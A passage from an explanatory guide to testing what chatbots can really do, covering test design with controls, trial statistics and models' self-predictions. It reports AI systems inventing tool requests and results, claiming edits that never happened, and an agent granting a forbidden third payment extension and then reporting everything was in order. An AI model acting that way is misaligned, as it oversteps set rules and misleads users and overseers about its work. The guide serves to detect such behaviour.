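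The shortest solution for N disks has this many moves:

moves = 2ᴺ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 255 moves with eight disks and 32,767 with 15. If each move takes ten tokens to write, the eight-disk solution is about 2,550 tokens long and the 15-disk solution more than 320,000. Critics replied that the models were failing to write out the solution rather than failing to find it.

In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the critics report that they instead asked several models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

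This result shows that a model may be able to give a method for solving a puzzle even if it cannot write out every step. It does not show that length caused the original failures, because the critics changed both the task and the length of the answer. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have reproduced the program from their training text. The critics also described their testing as preliminary.

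Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* gives other evidence against length as the only cause. Accuracy also collapsed on Checker Jumping puzzles with 24 moves and on River Crossing puzzles with 11 moves, an answer short enough to fit easily in a reply.

They also tested whether the failures were caused by sampling, the partly random way in which models usually choose each next token. Without sampling, DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks. With sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. In Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, R1 failed at size 4 without sampling but only at size 30 with it. Sampling was therefore not the main cause, but a single setting can greatly change the size at which a model fails.

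Small errors could explain part of a collapse without any sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of writing a perfect solution is:

P(perfect solution) = p^(2ᴺ − 1)

If errors were independent, a model with 99% accuracy per move would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, six disks 53%, seven 28% and eight 8%. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model that is good at single moves can seem to fail suddenly as disks are added.

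A better test of the length explanation changes only how much the model has to write at once. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes such a test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solves the puzzle in stages, with shorter replies. If illegal moves still occur in short replies, the limit on a single reply cannot be the whole explanation. The position of the first error also helps show whether the limit caused it. A correct list that breaks off suggests that the model reached the limit, but Qwen3-4B's illegal move came at move 23, far too early for the limit to explain it.

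The models did fail on long written solutions under the conditions tested, and length alone does not account for all of the failures. But the failures do not rule out that the models could solve the puzzle another way. Newer models may also manage larger puzzles, and some products let them run code. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, lists a tool in Claude's app called "bash_tool", a name that refers to running computer commands. With such a tool, a model can write and run a program that produces the list. Someone who needs the list should test the product with the tool on. Testing with the tool off shows what the model can do by itself.

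### Step 6: Check the documentation and the record of tool use

The provider's current help page may show that a product lacks a tool, which saves the user from repeatedly rewording an impossible request. It may also mention a setting or file size limit that could explain the failure.

A chatbot may be able to do things that the names of its tools don't suggest. Willison's list of tools for Claude's app has 23 entries, none with a timer in its name, but a model that can run commands might be able to time something by reading a computer's clock when the user says "start" and again when the user says "stop". The list also has separate entries for searching the web and fetching a page, so a product might offer one without the other.

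A record of tool use is evidence that a tool ran only if the product itself displays it, because the model can write text that looks the same. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that in Anthropic's missing-tool tests, earlier Claude models often wrote out both a made-up tool request and a made-up result. Computer output in the middle of a reply therefore doesn't prove that a program ran.

### Step 7: Note the product, version and date

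A result applies only to the configuration the user tested. A useful note might read, "ChatGPT, Plus plan, typed chat, GPT-6 Sol, web search on, 30 November 2026. Found the code on page 47." A user who also keeps the exact request and the test file can repeat the test after an update. Without these records, the user may keep avoiding a task that a newer version can do, or keep relying on the chatbot for one it can no longer do.

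### A stopwatch

To test whether a chatbot can measure time, the user says "start", starts a phone stopwatch at the same moment, and says "stop" after about 20 seconds. They repeat this in new chats with intervals of about 75 and 200 seconds, without telling the chatbot what the phone shows. Using three very different intervals makes it hard to succeed with one plausible answer, and 75 seconds is harder to guess than a minute.

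If success means being within two seconds, an answer chosen at random from 1 to 300 seconds has a 5 in 300 chance, or 1 in 60. The chance of three such successes is 1 in 216,000. Real guesses would favor round numbers, so this is only a rough figure.

These invented results illustrate three possible patterns, with all times in seconds:

| Phone | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
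| 20 | 21 | 25 | 45 |
| 75 | 77 | 95 | 58 |
| 200 | 201 | 250 | 52 |

Chatbot A probably has access to a clock. Chatbot B's times are about a quarter too long, but they rise with the real ones, so it has some information about time and may be estimating. Chatbot C's times have no clear relation to the phone's and are probably made up. If all of a chatbot's times were three seconds too long, the cause would more likely be a delay in sending the messages than a faulty clock.

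As a control, the user opens a new chat and, without having started anything, asks, "How long did I just run?" If the chatbot gives a specific time, it has made it up.

### A code on a late page of a PDF

The user takes a 60-page document, adds the sentence "The reference for this chapter is 7QX4MD" to page 47, and saves it as a PDF with a neutral file name. In a new chat, they attach the file and ask for the reference on that page. For the control, they attach a copy without the sentence, and if the chatbot still gives a code, it has invented it.

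If the chatbot misses the code in the original file, the user can attach page 47 by itself. If the chatbot then finds the code, that suggests the document's length caused the failure. The product may have cut the document off or passed only some passages to the model. The user can also put a second code on page 2. A chatbot that finds only that code may not have received the later pages.

If the chatbot fails on page 47 even when given only that page, the page's format may be the problem. A scanned page is a picture of text, and some file readers extract only selectable text. Converting the page to ordinary text and repeating the request would test this explanation.

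### A web page the user has just changed

A chatbot can often describe a well-known website from its training text, so the test needs a page that has just changed. Someone with a public blog might add "Today's word is copperlantern" to an old post, then ask the chatbot to open the address and report today's word. As a control, they would also give it a nonexistent address on the same blog.

If the chatbot gives the word, it has seen the new version. If it describes the old post, it may have relied on a stored copy, which can happen even when the browsing tool works as intended. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT switched to stored copies of web pages once it had used a connector (a link to another service, such as the user's email). OpenAI did this to prevent malicious pages from extracting private information. Running the test in a new chat, before the chatbot has used a connector, would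 avoid this problem.

If the chatbot says it cannot open the page, the user should try a page on another site, since some sites block automated visitors. A user who runs a website may also be able to check its log to see whether the chatbot requested a page.

### Memory across conversations

To test memory across chats, the user tells the chatbot something it could not guess, such as "Remember that the code name of my garden project is Heron 5283," then opens a new chat and asks for the code name. Asking in the same chat would not test this memory, because the model still receives the sentence as part of its input. This is the only test that requires the memory feature to be on.

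For the control, the user asks for the code name of a kitchen project they have never mentioned. If the chatbot answers "Heron 5283" to both questions, it has remembered the name but not what it refers to. If it invents a new name, its other claims to remember things are also worth checking.

Some products carry information between chats by saving short notes that the user can read in the settings, while others search old conversations. Willison's list for Claude's app includes "conversation_search" and "recent_chats", whose names suggest the second method. If the chatbot can still give the code name when there is no saved note, it probably searched old chats. The method matters to a user who plans to delete old chats, because the information may disappear with them.

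### An edit or a message

Reviewers at SlashGear found that ChatGPT would say it had changed a design in Canva, a graphic design program, when it had not. It also gave incorrect details of properties and their availability on the travel site Booking.com. The reviewers did not report how often these errors occurred, so their findings are a reason to test a chatbot's connections to other services but do not show how reliable those connections are.

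A user can check whether a chatbot made an edit by looking where the edit should appear. For example, the user can copy a Canva design, ask the chatbot to change the copy's title to a random code, and then open the copy in Canva. Reloading the page before checking the title rules out an old view of the design. Testing on a copy is important because the chatbot may edit the wrong thing.

To test whether a chatbot can send email, the user can ask it to write to a second address they own and then check that inbox. A draft on the screen or the words "Message sent" do not prove that the email was sent. As a control, the user can ask the chatbot to edit a design that does not exist, such as "the blue poster called Heron". If it reports having changed the poster, it will probably also report other edits it has not made.

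If the edit is missing, the record of tool use can help explain why. If the product shows no request to Canva, the model probably never tried to make the edit. A request followed by an error may mean that the connection was lost or a permission was missing, and the same edit may work once the user reconnects the account.

### From results to likely causes

Each pattern in the following table applies only if the user repeated the test often enough to rule out a lucky or unlucky attempt. Several causes can occur together, so the last column lists ways to check the diagnosis.

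| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Every version fails, and the documentation lists no suitable tool | Missing tool | Try a product that has the tool |
| The input arrived and the tools work, but even small, clear tasks fail | Task beyond the model's ability | Try another model with the same input |
| Small tasks work and large ones fail | A length limit, or errors that build up over many steps | Split the task and find the first error |
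| The task works in one file format but not in another | A problem reading the input | Ask for a direct quote from the file |
| A clearer request works | Unclear wording | Return to the old wording and see whether it fails again |
| A new chat works and the old one does not | Something in the earlier conversation | Paste the same request into both |
| The same request sometimes works and sometimes fails | Unreliable ability, or a change of model between attempts | Fix the model and count more attempts |
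| The chatbot says it cannot do the task, but does it when asked directly | False denial | Check the result outside the chat |
| The chatbot refuses one subject but performs the same operation on another | A provider's rule | Read the provider's policies |
| The chatbot reports success, but nothing has changed and no tool use is visible | Invented action | Ask for an edit to something that does not exist |
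| The product shows a request to a tool, but nothing has changed | Failed connection, missing permission or wrong destination | Reconnect the account and look for the change elsewhere |
| The chatbot gives a specific wrong answer when the input is missing | Tendency to invent | Allow "I don't know" and loosen the output format |
| The chatbot gives the correct answer when the input is missing | A task it can guess or recall, or information from another source | Use a new random code with memory off |
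| A task that used to work now fails | A change in the product, a setting or a usage limit | Compare the version and settings with the earlier note |

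## How many trials are needed and how to read them

A chatbot that finds the code on page 47 today may miss it tomorrow, even if the user repeats the request word for word, so one trial is weak evidence of its success rate. The number of trials needed depends on what the user wants to rule out.

### Different answers to identical prompts

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, measured how much ChatGPT's answers vary. They asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 business research articles was true or false. They sent each prompt ten times, first to GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and then to GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, and compared the answers with the articles' findings.

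| Answers to ten identical prompts | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten right | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| All ten wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some right, some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |

HealthDay (2026) quotes Cicek, of Washington State University, as saying that in several cases there were "five true, five false". Someone who asked only once about one of those hypotheses would have had a 50% chance of getting the right answer. The university's press release, *AI gets a D*, gives 73% as the share of statements that ChatGPT judged consistently, but that figure leaves out the hypotheses it got wrong all ten times. With those included, ChatGPT gave ten identical answers for 86.8% of the hypotheses in 2025.

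The average of 80% hides large differences between hypotheses. GPT-5 mini's success rate was close to 100% on most hypotheses and close to zero on many others. If it had had an 80% chance of being right on every hypothesis, it would have answered all ten prompts correctly for only 11% of them (0.8¹⁰), and would almost never have been wrong all ten times. Conversely, a stable average can hide unstable individual answers. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), researchers repeated multiple-choice tests ten times. Each model's overall accuracy hardly changed, but small models answered only about 50% to 80% of the questions consistently.

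Answers vary mainly because of sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero the model should always choose the most likely one, but tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the provider groups requests, can change which token that is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. Depending on the setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and each then built on the text it had already written.

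*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, at temperatures above zero, such rounding differences matter most for tokens the model gives a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1. A chatbot will therefore probably name the capital of France the same way every time, but its answers may vary a great deal on a question where it gives several answers similar probabilities.

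### A run of failures

Suppose a chatbot succeeds at a task with probability p, and a user tries it n times in separate new chats. The chance that every attempt fails is:

P(n failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A common convention is to reject any success rate that would produce such a run of failures less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that survives:

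highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row, no successes | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |

A chatbot that fails all three of its trials might still succeed more often than not. Even ten failures in ten trials leave room for a success rate of one in four. If all n trials fail and n is at least ten, the highest plausible success rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that when a task has no successes, the usual formula for the margin of error gives zero, which makes a success rate of zero look certain.

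Users usually need to show only that a chatbot succeeds too rarely to be useful, which may take far fewer trials than showing that it can never do the task. If a task requires a success rate of at least 80%, two failures in a row are already strong evidence against the chatbot, because one that succeeds 80% of the time would fail twice in a row only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If a 50% success rate would be enough, it takes five failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%. It takes 14 if the user can accept four bad suggestions in five, as someone looking for title ideas might.

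The 4% applies to one task that the user chose in advance. If a user tries 20 tasks twice each, and the chatbot has an 80% success rate on every task, there is a 56% chance that it will fail at least one of them both times. A user who notices such a result among many should run a few new trials of that task before concluding that the chatbot can't do it.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to runs of successes. After n successes and no failures, the lowest plausible success rate is 0.05^(1/n). Ten successes in a row support a rate of at least 74%. It takes 59 to support 95% and 299 to support 99%. Showing that a chatbot is highly reliable therefore takes many more trials than showing that it is unreliable.

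All these calculations assume that one result doesn't influence the next, so ten attempts in the same chat may provide little more evidence than one.

### Lucky guesses

A random five-digit code is almost impossible to guess, but a chatbot that guesses on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. If it guesses on ten such questions, it has an 8% chance of getting at least five right and a 2% chance of getting at least six. By the usual 5% threshold, it needs at least six correct answers to rule out pure guessing.

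If a chatbot either knows an answer or guesses at random, its accuracy can be adjusted for luck:

share known = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Chance accuracy on a true-or-false question is 50%, so the 80% accuracy in the study by Cicek and colleagues becomes (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 60%, after adjusting for chance. But GPT-5 mini leaned strongly toward "true" and recognized only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. It could have reached 80% overall only if the articles supported at least 76% of the hypotheses. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%, so even the adjusted figure overstates how well GPT-5 mini did. Someone who tests a chatbot with yes-or-no questions should include about as many whose correct answer is "yes" as "no".

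Repeating the same question doesn't rule out a lucky guess, because the model may give the same guess every time. Asking for five different codes on five different pages gives better evidence than asking for the same code five times.

### Comparing two versions of a request

Suppose a chatbot reads the total from a photographed receipt correctly in 2 of 10 attempts. When the user types in the prices instead, it gets the total right in 8 of 10. Typing in the prices seems to help, but the difference could be luck.

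Fisher's exact test works out how likely this is. There were ten successes in 20 attempts. If the change made no difference, any ten of the 20 attempts were equally likely to be the successful ones, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them. In 2,025 of these, exactly two successes fall among the photo attempts. In another 100, one does, and in a single case none do. The chance of two or fewer is therefore:

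(2,025 + 100 + 1) ÷ 184,756 ≈ 0.0115

A gap this large in the other direction would be just as surprising, so we double the total to about 0.023. This is the p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. It is not the probability that the change had no effect. A p-value of 0.023 is reasonable evidence that typing in the prices helped.

Small tests can easily mislead. Results of 1 in 5 and 4 in 5 differ by 60 percentage points, but their p-value is 0.21. Even 3 in 10 against 7 in 10 gives a p-value of 0.18, so a large difference may be due to chance.

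It is best to alternate between the two versions of the request instead of running all ten attempts with one and then all ten with the other. Otherwise, if the user reaches a usage limit halfway through and the product switches to a fallback model, the switch could look like an effect of the new request.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Some uses need only one success, while others need the chatbot to succeed every time. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chances over k attempts are:

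P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(success every time) = pᵏ

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that rebooks flights with a success rate of 70%. Over three attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 34.3% chance of succeeding all three times.

One success in several tries is enough when the user can recognize a good result and failures do little harm. For example, someone who needs a spreadsheet formula can try several suggestions on a few rows and keep the one that works. But a chatbot that sends medication reminders has to succeed every time, because a later reminder doesn't make up for a missed one.

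Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found in *One Success Isn't Reliability* that two models with almost the same average success rate suited different uses. They gave AI agents 507 customer service and office support tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked the resulting database records, so an agent could not pass just by claiming success.

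| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks completed at least once in 20 attempts | 360 (71.0%) | 476 (93.9%) |
| Tasks completed in all 20 attempts | 231 (45.6%) | 68 (13.4%) |

Kimi-K3 completed more tasks at least once, but Astra was more consistent. Astra either always succeeded or always failed on 378 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on 99. A single trial would usually have predicted Astra's later results on the same task, but not Kimi-K3's. Users don't know in advance which kind of model they have, and need several trials to find out. Another AI model played the customer in these tests, and its wording varied slightly between attempts, so the results also reflect how well the agents handled those differences.

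Retrying is risky when an action has lasting effects. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent gave an insurance customer a third payment extension when the rules allowed only two, then reported that everything was in order. Anyone relying on that report would have had no reason to retry, and retrying alone would not have undone the extension.

Milletarì and Kundu explain that cubing the success rate from a small test gives, on average, too high an estimate of the chance of three successes in a row. If a chatbot succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, for example, this method gives 0.8³, or 51%. An unbiased estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of three trials that contain only successes. The ten trials form 120 groups of three, and 56 of them contain only successes, which gives 47%.

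### One trial of a timer

Some single trials are strong evidence. Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that a voice chatbot has no timer, and asks it to time an interval that they also measure with a phone. In this invented example, the reading is more than five seconds off in 95% of trials if the chatbot has no timer, but in only 2% if it has one. The chatbot's reading turns out to be 30 seconds off. The likelihood ratio, which compares how common such a reading is with and without a timer, is:

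0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5

A probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5. Multiplying by 47.5 gives odds of about 71, or a probability of 98.6% that the chatbot has no timer. An evasive reply with a ratio of 1.5 would have raised the probability to only 69%.

An accurate reading, with a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.98 (about 0.05), would have lowered the probability that the timer is missing from 60% to about 7%.

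The result depends heavily on how often a working timer gives a bad reading. If poor connections caused large errors in 20% of trials with a working timer, the ratio would fall to 4.75 and the probability would be 88%. A second bad reading over the same poor connection would add less evidence than the first, because both could have the same cause.

One bad reading can be so informative because working timers rarely fail, but most abilities are less reliable. If a chatbot that has an ability succeeds 80% of the time, and one that lacks it always fails, a single failure is only 5 times (1 ÷ 0.2) as likely when the ability is missing as when it is present. Starting from even odds, one failure makes it 83% likely that the ability is missing. A second independent failure raises that to 96%.

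### When repeated answers agree

Asking a chatbot the same question several times can show whether its answer is stable, but a stable answer may still be wrong. In the 2025 results from Cicek and colleagues, when all ten answers about a hypothesis matched, they were right 84% of the time, only slightly more often than the average answer. Disagreement was more informative, because GPT-5 mini was right only about 54% of the time on hypotheses with mixed answers.

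Reasoning can make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi, who compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off, also measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, the chance that two of the wrong answers match is:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

For example, if five wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 7 and 9, C is (3 × 2) ÷ (5 × 4), or 0.3.

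Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of problems. On MATH-500, the average for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.509 with reasoning and 0.379 without it. Several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly that all ten were in the same direction. The models also got fewer problems wrong with reasoning on, which could have distorted the comparisons. Althoubi therefore repeated them using only problems on which both versions made at least two errors. One comparison had too few such problems, but the other nine gave the same result.

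Turning reasoning off is not a good remedy. On average, the models got more than half of their attempts wrong on 36.9% of problems without reasoning, compared with 13.6% with it. Agreement was also still a useful sign on MATH-500 with reasoning on, with an AUROC of 0.918 for the smaller model, compared with 0.952 with reasoning off.

Agreement can be much less reliable on other questions. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on difficult science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is rough because the data came from students' separate runs and don't include the exact model versions. Ding also found that shuffling the answer options reduced the accuracy of the most common answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement probably reflected a preference for a position in the list. Users who repeat a multiple-choice question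 should therefore shuffle the options.

### Other wordings and other tasks

Ten failures with one wording put an upper limit on the success rate for that wording only. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each with the opening "Please answer the following question" and 100 times each with "I order you to answer the following question". The success rates differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another, but there was no significant difference between the two openings across all the questions.

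Politeness therefore doesn't reliably help or hurt, but a small change in wording may greatly affect a particular request. The largest differences were found by searching through 198 questions, which makes extreme results more likely, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce 60-point gaps with 100 attempts per wording. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. If a chatbot fails five times with one wording, the user will usually learn more from trying a clearly different one than from repeating the first a sixth time.

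A user who wants to test a whole type of task, such as reading forms, also has to allow for differences between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu divide the uncertainty in an average success rate into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task) ÷ number of tasks

Repeating each task reduces only the uncertainty from variation within tasks, while trying more tasks also reduces the uncertainty from variation between them. In a simulation of 20 tasks run 20 times each, the average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent tasks gave a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in the average) of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3.

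Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot can read one particular form should test it on that form repeatedly. If the question is whether it can read forms in general, trying 20 different forms once each is better than trying one form 20 times, as long as the 20 resemble the forms the user will need.

### When to stop testing

A user should decide on the number of trials and the required result before starting. Someone who keeps trying until the chatbot succeeds will almost always conclude that it works. A chatbot that succeeds only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

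For everyday purposes, one reasonable rule is to run ten trials and require at least eight successes. A chatbot with a true success rate of 90% passes this test 93% of the time, and one with a rate of 50% passes 5% of the time. One with a rate of 80% fails about a third of the time, so the rule can't settle borderline cases. The user can stop after the third failure, since eight successes are then impossible.

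Meincke and colleagues compared three standards for passing a question: correct answers in all 100 attempts, in at least 90, or in at least 51. They suggest the strictest standard for uses where no error is acceptable, and the middle one where human-level errors are tolerable. The majority standard may be enough if the user plans to ask several times and take the most common answer. With the original formatted prompt, GPT-4o's pass rate was 18 percentage points higher under the majority standard than under the strictest one.

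It also makes sense to stop testing when more trials would take more effort than doing the task another way. If a chatbot has failed twice to set a timer and the user's phone has one, the user doesn't need to know the chatbot's exact success rate.

### Results after an update

*From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) notes that the same prompt may give different outputs with different models or model versions. On the tasks used by Li and colleagues, for example, the older GPT-5.4 had an average success rate of 65.4%, compared with 58.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra failed all 20 attempts on 147 tasks, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on at least 102 tasks that Astra never completed. But Astra completed 231 tasks in every attempt, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4. Someone who switched from GPT-5.4 to Astra would have lost some abilities but gained reliability on other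 tasks.

Old results can still help a user decide what to test first. Cicek and colleagues found that the hypotheses GPT-3.5 got wrong in 2024 tended to be the ones GPT-5 mini got wrong a year later. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match.

After an update, the user can repeat the saved test a few times, but a single failure is weak evidence that the chatbot has become worse. If it succeeded in 10 of 10 trials before the update and 4 of 5 after it, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.33, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it succeeded in only 2 of 5 after the update, the p-value is 0.022, and the user should stop relying on the old result.

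## How to check whether a chatbot's reports of its limits can be relied on

If a chatbot could predict which tasks it would get wrong, a user could skip much of the testing of new tasks. To find out whether it can, the user can ask for a prediction before each of a series of tasks and compare the predictions with the results.

### Collecting the predictions

The tasks should resemble the user's own work and vary in difficulty, and the user must be able to check each result outside the chat. If the chatbot succeeds at every task, the test can't show whether it would have predicted a failure. About 20 tasks are enough for a first impression.

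For each task, the user opens a new chat, pastes in the whole request with any files, and adds something like, "Don't do this yet. How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that you would get it right in one attempt?" Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used a similar prompt in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* To encourage careful estimates, they added a warning that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake.

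The user then runs the task in another new chat, with the same model and tools, so that the prediction can't affect the answer. It helps to judge the result before looking back at the prediction, because a near miss looks more like a success when the chatbot had predicted "95%".

Models that reason before replying may work out the whole answer before they give a prediction, so Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off for short tasks. A user who can't turn it off may be measuring how well the chatbot judges an answer it already has, rather than how well it predicts.

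### Scoring yes-or-no predictions

Suppose a chatbot answers only "yes, I can do this" or "no, I can't" before each of 20 tasks, and then succeeds at 12 of them. These are invented results:

| Prediction | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| "No" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Without any prediction, the user would put the chance of success at 12 in 20, or 60%. After a "yes", that rises only to 11 in 17, or 65%, because the chatbot also said "yes" before six of its eight failures.

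A "no" says more. The chatbot gave this answer before 2 of 8 failures and 1 of 12 successes:

likelihood ratio of "no" = (2 ÷ 8) ÷ (1 ÷ 12) = 3

"No" was therefore three times as common before failures as before successes, and it lowers the chance of success from 60% to 33%.

However, three "no" answers are too few to rely on. If the chatbot had given them at random over the 20 tasks, at least two would have landed on failures 34% of the time. With the same proportions over 100 tasks, ten of 15 "no" answers would come before failures, and random answers would do at least that well only about 2% of the time.

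Real chatbots can express doubt just as rarely. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* reports how confident several models were in their answers to 237 exam questions. GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 8 or more to 165 of its 166 right answers, but also to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Its high-confidence answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 70% for all its answers. It gave a lower score only five times, and four of those answers were wrong. The models stated their confidence along with each answer, so these figures don't show how well they would have predicted their results beforehand.

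### Overconfidence and the ability to tell tasks apart

A chatbot's predictions can be too high overall and still be useful, so it is best to score two things separately. Overconfidence is the gap between the predicted and the actual success rate:

overconfidence = average prediction − actual success rate

In the example, the chatbot predicted success on 17 of 20 tasks, or 85%, but succeeded on 60%, so it was overconfident by 25 percentage points. Its AUROC, which measures how well its predictions separated the tasks it completed from those it failed, was 0.58, only slightly better than guessing.

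Percentages show why the two scores need not agree. Imagine two other chatbots that each succeed at 12 of the 20 tasks:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before each success | 90% | 60% |
| Prediction before each failure | 80% | 60% |
| Average prediction | 86% | 60% |
| Overconfidence | 26 points | 0 points |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |

Chatbot B's predictions are useless for deciding which tasks to give it, even though it looks more honest. Chatbot A is far too optimistic, but a user who treats any prediction below 85% as a "no" would avoid every failure. A cutoff chosen to fit 20 results will usually do worse on the next 20, so the user should test it on new tasks.

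Psychologists call these two qualities calibration and resolution. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on both. The researchers typed their questions into the chat window, as an ordinary user would. In one study, ChatGPT-3.5 picked the winners of American football games each week and then estimated how many of its picks would be right. Over nine weeks, its average estimate was 67.1% and its average accuracy was 66.4%.

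That is excellent calibration, but the estimates hardly changed from week to week. Their standard deviation was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the actual results. An estimate of "about two-thirds" every time would have given ChatGPT much the same calibration. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, predicted 65.7% and got 56.7%. The 502 human participants were slightly underconfident on average, expecting 58.7% and getting 60.6%.

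A user can partly correct for overconfidence. If a chatbot's predictions for a type of task have averaged 20 points too high, its next "90%" is better read as 70%. But this doesn't help if the chatbot gives the same figure whatever the task. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, all the models stated a confidence above 80% on medical exam questions whether they were right or wrong, although the internal probabilities of their answers tended to differ between right and wrong answers.

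### Predictions before and during the work

Most models tested by Barkan and colleagues were like a mixture of chatbots A and B. Before each of 1,140 short programming tasks, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of success. All of them were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Predictions tended to improve with capability only in the Claude family, so a newer or stronger model isn't necessarily better at predicting its own success.

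Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They used a game in which a model could accept or decline each of nine programming contracts. For each contract it accepted, the model earned $1 if its code passed the tests and lost $1 if it didn't. On average, the model was able to complete half of the contracts, so accepting them all would earn nothing, while perfectly predicting which ones it could complete would earn 50 cents per contract. The model could see its earlier contracts and the results of those it had accepted.

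In 512 rounds of the game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned by the fifth contract to accept only about half of them, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned almost nothing. The models that improved made money mainly by declining more contracts, and became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. All of them still predicted success more than half the time on average, although they could not do half of the tasks.

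The models' decisions matched their stated predictions fairly well. Each model tended to accept contracts when its prediction was above a certain percentage and decline them when it was below, but the predictions were too high. A user could try telling a chatbot how it did on earlier tasks before asking for its next prediction, and should score those predictions separately from the ones it makes without this information.

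The game is a limited test of self-knowledge because, for most of the models, Barkan and colleagues used tasks that either every model had solved or every model had failed. A model could therefore make good predictions based on what is hard for language models in general, without any information specific to its own abilities.

Their last experiment tested ten model configurations on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that take many steps to fix. After every step, the model estimated its chance of success. All of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved and more slowly on tasks they eventually failed. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

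Reasoning models did no better than the others. Estimates made after submission separated successes from failures significantly better than those made after the first step, but only in four of the ten cases. Several Sonnet models did improve when asked to look back at their finished work. A chatbot's growing optimism during a long job is therefore not a good sign of progress, and asking it once it has finished may be more informative. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the details may differ for current models.

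A chatbot's estimate of its own performance doesn't always become more accurate after it has done the task. Cash and colleagues found this when they gave chatbots 20 hand-drawn sketches to identify. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article about the research, Bittel reports that Gemini predicted it would get an average of 10.03 sketches right. It got 0.93 right, then estimated that it had got 14.40. People in the study were also overconfident, but they typically lowered their estimates afterwards.

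Cash nevertheless recommends asking a chatbot how confident it is when a question matters, because low confidence is a good reason to distrust the answer. This fits the example of 20 tasks, in which a "no" was more informative than a "yes". High confidence is not a good reason to trust an answer, since Gemini's estimate was high even though nearly all of its answers were wrong.

### Consistent answers about limits

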